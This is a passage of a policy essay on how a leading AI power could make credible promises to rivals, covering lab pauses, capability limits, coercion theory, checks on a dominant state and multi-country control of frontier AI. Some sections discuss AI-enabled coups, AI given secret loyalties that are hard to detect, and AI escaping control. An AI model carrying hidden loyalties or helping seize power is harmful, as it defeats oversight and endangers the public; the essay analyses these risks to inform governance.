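On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and stay below it until they could monitor their models better. Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limit would be based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions.

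Exame reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they would be. If these are natural logarithms, a model's predictions at 0.69 would be, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Compute ceilings get looser as algorithms improve. A perplexity limit would partly avoid this weakness because it measures the result of training. But laboratories use different data, and training after the main stage can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, and no companies have announced an agreement to adopt one.

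On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two companies were still proposing different rules.

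Six weeks is nearly a quarter of America's lead of about half a year over China. But the national lead will hardly shrink if other American companies keep going. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing. The 14-day wait is short too, and would cover only 16 percent of the time between models if a company produced a new frontier model every 90 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would cover at least two-thirds of that time. Even then, the company could keep using its older models for research.

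The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic will also decide for itself when the delay should end. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that there was probably some delay. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could provide better evidence if they were free to publish what they saw. Beijing might still distrust them, and Washington would probably not let Chinese evaluators replace them.

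### The government's hold over companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not solve this problem. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking the law, and it gives foreign governments no rights.

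The US government has stronger tools than the accord. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and restrict access. Fortune writes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. These interventions held back models for about as long as the companies' own pauses did. Because the government can intervene this way, a developer cannot promise another country lasting access to its models.

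The government can also punish a company for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Reuters later reported signs that the dispute was easing in parts of the government. The case shows that a company can refuse its own government, but that refusing may achieve little, since US forces were using the company's model in Iran at the time.

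Amodei now wants the government to have more power over companies, because a single developer that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. He proposes letting regulators block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Trump has rejected calls to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Democrats' victories in the November elections make regulation more likely to reach a vote, but the president could still oppose it.

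### Could a company reassure Beijing?

A company can reassure a foreign government about some risks by reporting accidents quickly, publishing its safety methods and letting outsiders test models before release. These steps would help China judge whether American AI was likely to escape control, which would endanger China no matter who built the AI. A company could also promise not to build a particular weapon. Beijing might value that promise, but it would have to consider whether another supplier would build the weapon instead.

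China would mainly fear that the United States might gain decisive power, and one company's restraint would do little to prevent that. Suppose five American developers all promised to stay below a limit, and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise. If their decisions were independent, there would be only a 59 percent chance that all five complied. Competition would probably make matters worse, because one company's breach would give the others a reason to break their promises too. A law binding every developer would be more convincing, but China would then be relying on the US government.

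Foreign shareholders, as in Bostrom's plan for open global investment, might make a company slightly more trustworthy, but they could not stop the US government from overriding the company in a crisis. A company's promise would be worth most to Beijing if the company were strong enough to defy the US government. But a company that strong could also threaten the United States, so Americans would have good reason not to let it become that strong.

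## What would keep the leading actor itself in check?

Since no company can bind the US government, rivals have to judge the government's own promises. These promises become harder to believe as the American lead grows, because a stronger state loses less by breaking them.

### Why strength makes promises less believable

A threat works only if the target expects to be safe after complying. If the United States told China to stop a training run, China would have to expect an attack if it refused and none if it obeyed. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. A state that would probably win a war can easily carry out its threat, and it can just as easily make another demand after the target complies. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on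 coercion, describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make its threats more believable also undermine its promises of restraint.

This may help explain why powerful states so often fail to get their way. *When Do Threats Work?* cites three counts, in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time. These rates may understate the value of power, since a government that frightens easily may give way before anyone threatens it.

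Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. It said it looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened to pressure US forces if Washington refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the average changes in respondents' answers, adjusted for their backgrounds.

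| Change in the story | Belief in China's promise (5-point scale) | Belief in its threat (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | −0.21 | +0.45 | −0.20 |
| China kept its earlier deal | +0.35 | No clear effect | −0.25 |

People trusted a stronger China less but feared it more, and on balance they were readier to give in to it. A record of restraint reduced resistance by about 13 percent without making China's threat less believable. These are small effects on members of the public, who may reason differently from political leaders. The stakes also differ, because giving up frontier AI, unlike giving up some distant islands, might leave a country unable to resist the next demand. Cebul and colleagues add that if a state's threats are already believable, more power may do little to strengthen them while still making its promises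 less believable. The United States may be close to that point with many countries.

A weaker rival also needs less trust to accept an offer, because it has less chance of winning the race. In the earlier example of an offer worth 4, a fall in the rival's chance of winning from 25 to 10 percent reduced the trust it needed from 75 to 45 percent. If its actual trust fell from 60 to 50 percent over the same period, it would now accept the offer. If its trust fell to 40 percent, it would still refuse. A growing lead can therefore make agreement easier or harder, depending on how much it reduces the rival's trust.

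*When Do Threats Work?* gives three reasons why a government might expect punishment even if it complied:

- **Other demands.** South Africa's leaders thought that giving up their nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because the sanctions were also meant to end apartheid.
- **Other states.** Iran had to consider whether Israel would attack even if Washington was satisfied.
- **New information.** A concession may reveal something that prompts further threats. Iraq admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew, and they never considered it enough. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

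All three problems would apply to China. Washington also has disputes with Beijing over trade, Congress or an ally could impose new restrictions after a deal, and a register of Chinese data centres could show an attacker where to strike. The United States could reduce the first problem by tying specific chip controls to specific AI limits, so that China would get relief for complying regardless of other disputes.

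Libya shows what assurances can achieve and why governments distrust them. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up his nuclear programme, partly by showing him intelligence they already had, so he knew his concessions would reveal little. Eight years later, American and British air power helped topple him. A record of restraint can also end when leaders change. Otto von Bismarck built one for Germany after it defeated Austria and France, but his successors abandoned that restraint.

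### Can a dominant state bind itself?

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), a study of the settlements that followed major wars, argues that a dominant state can gain by limiting its own power. In Ikenberry's account, the winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order they are willing to join. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Institutions can help by setting rules that also bind the winner. The winner gives up some short-term gains, and in return the rules may keep protecting its interests after its power has declined.

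Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution. A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winner cannot take everything and the loser can compete again. Similarly, institutions can "limit the returns to power" between states. He thinks a very unequal balance of power makes this bargain easier, because the leader can trade away more and weaker states have more to fear without a deal. He also expects democracies to bind themselves more effectively. His main example is the order that the United States built after 1945, including the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions.

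The obvious objection to relying on institutions is that the leader can leave them. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that they bind a dominant state as Ikenberry describes. Glaser (2019) argues in *A Flawed Framework* that although breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation, the immediate gain may far outweigh that future harm when the stakes are high. Weak states need protection most in these cases. Glaser points out that after the Second World War, Britain and France wanted American troops to contain a recovered West Germany because they did not trust a purely European institution to do it.

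Ikenberry's evidence also comes mainly from relations among allies. The Soviet Union was outside the main Western institutions, so Glaser thinks we can learn little from them about how a leader could reassure its chief rival. Ikenberry does offer one case involving the Soviet Union, arguing that its leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons, so its leaders did not have to rely on those institutions for their survival.

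In a later essay, Ikenberry revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. The United States had turned against the institutions it built. They may have restrained it before then, but China could not count on the United States staying in an AI institution permanently.

Institutions seem most useful against small betrayals, such as overcharging partners for access or ignoring their complaints. Damage to its reputation would hardly deter a state that expected to gain control of the world by breaking an agreement. Its partners would need some power to stop it that did not depend on its consent.

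### Enough power to enforce but not to dominate

A leading power could solve much of this problem if it were strong enough to catch and stop a rival's breakout but too weak to subjugate the rival. That level of power may exist, at least in military terms, because it is easier to disable an AI project than a nuclear arsenal. Suppose a secret project has five large sites, the rival has 300 nuclear weapons, and each attempt to disable a site or weapon has the same, independent chance of success.

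| Chance of disabling each target | Chance of disabling all five AI sites | Chance of disabling all 300 weapons | Average number of weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | Almost none | 15 |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 97% | 0.03 |

At 99 percent, the leading power could almost certainly stop the project but would be reckless to try to disarm its rival. It could also try again if it missed a data centre, whereas a single surviving nuclear weapon might destroy one of its cities. The difference between the two tasks would be smaller if one flaw, for example in the rival's command system, could disable many weapons at once.

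Outside nuclear war, it is harder to separate the tools for enforcing limits on AI from tools that could serve other ends. Software that can locate hidden AI projects could probably uncover many other secrets, and a cyberattack that shuts down data centres could be adapted to shut down banks. Enforcement would take less power if rivals cooperated. If they admitted inspectors and the leading power controlled the supply of new chips, it would need fewer such tools.

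The gap may also be temporary. A state that stopped everyone else's frontier projects while continuing its own would keep getting stronger, and might eventually be able to disarm its rivals too. To remain too weak to dominate, it would have to accept a limit on its own AI, even if that limit were somewhat higher than the one it enforced on others.

The leading power faces many checks when its lead is a matter of months and nuclear forces are intact, as is the case today. China can retaliate, copy American methods, restrict minerals or keep racing. American courts, voters and companies can still object, and the work still depends on people who could refuse to do it. Enforcement is difficult because the United States could not forcibly stop a large Chinese project without risking a major war.

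A lead of years would weaken some of these checks. China could no longer expect to catch up soon, and losing access to Chinese minerals or markets might matter less to a much richer United States. If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would still be safe from invasion, though it might have to accept American terms on trade and technology. China would also have time to build more submarines and find allies, and Americans would have time to hold elections and pass laws. The leading power is most likely to pass the test with a lead of this size, provided it limits itself before the lead grows.

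A monopoly after very rapid progress would leave few outside checks. If the change took weeks, no state could build new forces or negotiate new rules in time. Rivals might still have working nuclear weapons, but neither they nor the leading power could be sure. The remaining restraints would be those built into the AI and its data centres beforehand, and the willingness of insiders to disobey.

### The first project as a world government

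In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If the project can control its AI, somebody must decide which rules the AI follows and settle cases the rules leave unclear. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board. By default, the board would then control the AI and any later systems the AI helped build.

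If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other states without bloodshed. It could also stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board might hand power back, for example by releasing the models, but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative and their note unfinished. They describe a future in which bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up. In their view, the danger depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first.

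They would prefer several democracies to run the project under a temporary agreement. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country might use advanced technology to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and win more votes. They advise against giving authoritarian states much formal power, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31 percent agreed.

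A coalition would reduce the danger of one government seizing control, but it would also remove an outside check. MacAskill and Hadshar note that other countries could put pressure on a single leading state by withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the whole supply chain would be much less vulnerable to such pressure. China would then depend on the coalition's promise to respect its sovereignty, and the coalition's great strength would make that promise hard to believe. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that outsiders might steal the model, take short cuts on safety or attack, so they want to offer them major benefits and credible reassurance, but they do not say how to make the reassurance credible.

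### A coup inside the leading state

A promise also loses its value if the government that made it falls. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in established democracies. They see leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

Today, even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to fight for him and civil servants have to carry out his orders, so a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that outperformed human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber operations could make many of these people unnecessary. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three risks:

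- Leaders could build an AI workforce that was loyal to them alone.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that were hard to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that was capable of helping them take over.

The argument is plausible reasoning about AI that does not yet exist, so it gives no reliable estimate of how likely a coup would be. But it complicates the usual case for protecting a lead. A laboratory might let only a small group use its best model to stop China from stealing it, but then fewer people could notice misuse by that group. A central government project could end the race between American companies, but it would put their most powerful systems under one chain of command.

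Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to frontier systems among several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. That would make it harder for one company to control all of a government's AI, though rival suppliers' systems might have the same flaws if the suppliers had copied or bought from each other.

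Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes checks inside a US government project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. Auditors would be independent of the managers they reviewed, and staff could trigger an emergency pause or raise a formal objection through a representative who kept them anonymous. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

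These measures would help an honest leadership learn about danger, but they would do less against a president who ignored the board or appointed loyalists to it. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the emergencies that the project should plan for. She also wants a plan for using a decisive advantage peacefully, without provoking retaliation or taking away adversaries' sovereignty. She admits that this may be impossible, and says the project should then turn to diplomacy.

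### How well each check would hold

The checks on a leading power would weaken at different rates as its lead grew. The ratings below are rough, and the last column assumes that humans control the leader's AI.

| Check | Lead of months | Lead of years | Monopoly after very rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' nuclear forces | Strong against invasion | Probably still strong | Uncertain |
| Foreign inspectors | Useful warning | Useful while rivals can respond | Too late |
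| Divided custody of model weights | Strong if no full copy exists | Weaker as partners become dependent | Useful only if already in place |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Helpful | Important as AI replaces staff | Perhaps the last check |
| Courts and legislatures | Strong | Strong if well informed | Probably too slow |
| Expiry dates | Enforceable | Enforceable if partners can stop the project | A matter of goodwill |

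The great advantage of nuclear forces as a check is that a rival controls them itself and does not have to trust anyone. The leading power could strengthen this check by refusing to build AI systems for tracking submarines or mobile launchers. But nuclear weapons do not protect a middle power that has none, or Americans whose own government has been overthrown.

Foreign inspectors could discover an unauthorised training run but not stop it. Their warnings would be most useful while other states could still impose sanctions, cut off supplies or sabotage the project. Inspectors might also raise a false alarm that led to an attack, so any agreement would need a quick way to establish what they had seen.

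Divided custody would let partners stop a project without using force. Under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule for unlocking the model weights, the United States could misuse the model only if at least five of its eight partners agreed. If each partner independently had a 30 percent chance of giving in to American pressure, the chance of at least five giving in would be about 6 percent. If each had a 70 percent chance, it would be 81 percent. Allies that depend on the same protector would probably not decide independently, so one crisis might lead most of them to give in.

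AI systems could be trained to refuse orders to stage a coup or attack another country illegally. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. The model's refusals could replace some of the resistance that human soldiers and officials provide today. However, the people in charge could retrain the model or run another one without the restriction. China would have to verify which version the United States was using, not just read the published specification. The model might also have to decide whether an order was lawful during a crisis, when the facts were unclear and its users had reason to mislead it.

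Courts and legislatures can protect foreigners' interests as well as citizens' rights, but they can also undo a president's promises. The Reagan administration tried to separate its nuclear demands on South Africa from the dispute over apartheid, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions. For the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration arranged legislation that limited Congress's power to interfere with sanctions relief, according to *When Do Threats Work?*. A later administration withdrew from the agreement anyway. A treaty backed by legislation would be harder to abandon quietly and could require Congress to approve any dangerous use of AI. This check would work only if members of Congress knew what was happening in secret projects and had time to act.

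An expiry date gives weaker partners a chance to ask for better terms, as it did under Intelsat. In an AI project, their leverage would depend on what happens if nobody agrees on new terms. If the project continued by default, a dominant leader would have no reason to negotiate. If it needed fresh permission from several countries, as in Bostrom's mechanism, each renewal would give those countries influence. Frequent renewals would protect them better but could also make the leader rush to gain as much as possible before each deadline.

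### Several centres of power

Middle powers could try to create checks that the United States does not control. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), these countries' markets, regional standing and regulations give them influence over how companies deploy and document models. The paper also cites Leicht, who thinks using such regulation to restrain frontier development always had marginal effects and is now counterproductive. He argues that seeking AI sovereignty could leave middle powers on a "permanent periphery".

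His criticism is more persuasive about rules for selling AI products than about the supply of essential parts. A laboratory can delay a product in Europe and keep training its next model, but it cannot build advanced chips without Dutch machines. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have considerable leverage if they acted together. Using it would risk losing American protection, so they might hesitate until they believed an American monopoly was close.

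A more ambitious idea is a multi-sovereign version of MAIM. An international organisation would run frontier AI in a few secure data centres, where both the organisation and its member states could halt dangerous work. The organisation would help to stop projects outside the system, and its members could act against it if its leaders tried to seize power. Control would depend less on American restraint than under Hendrycks and colleagues' original scheme, but every member would have to accept that rivals could switch off its most valuable technology.

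Wrongful shutdowns would be less likely if it took more than one country to stop the work. Suppose ten members each had an independent 2 percent chance a year of using their switch by mistake or for blackmail. If any one of them could stop the project, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be about 18 percent. If two had to act together, it would be less than 2 percent. But a higher threshold would also make it easier for the leading power to protect itself by winning over a few members.

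Independent national programmes would provide a different kind of check, because a country with its own frontier AI could resist a leader that broke its word. They would also create more places where something could go wrong. If one programme had a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster a year across five such programmes would be nearly 10 percent. If competition made them hurry and doubled each one's risk, the total would rise to about 18 percent. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, adding competitors can also increase the danger.

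The political effects could be just as serious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that some governments will believe they cannot let anyone else reach superintelligence first. New AI programmes would give such a government more rivals to watch and perhaps attack. If AI progress proved slow, though, they would look more like ordinary industrial competition, and having several suppliers might make countries less vulnerable to American pressure.

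Several countries could share power over AI without building more frontier models. They could share access to a few models, hold parts of the encryption keys and control some of the data centres. This would avoid some of the racing and give them ways to resist a government that abused its position. But shared access would still spread dangerous capabilities, and countries with different interests might disagree about when to use their vetoes.
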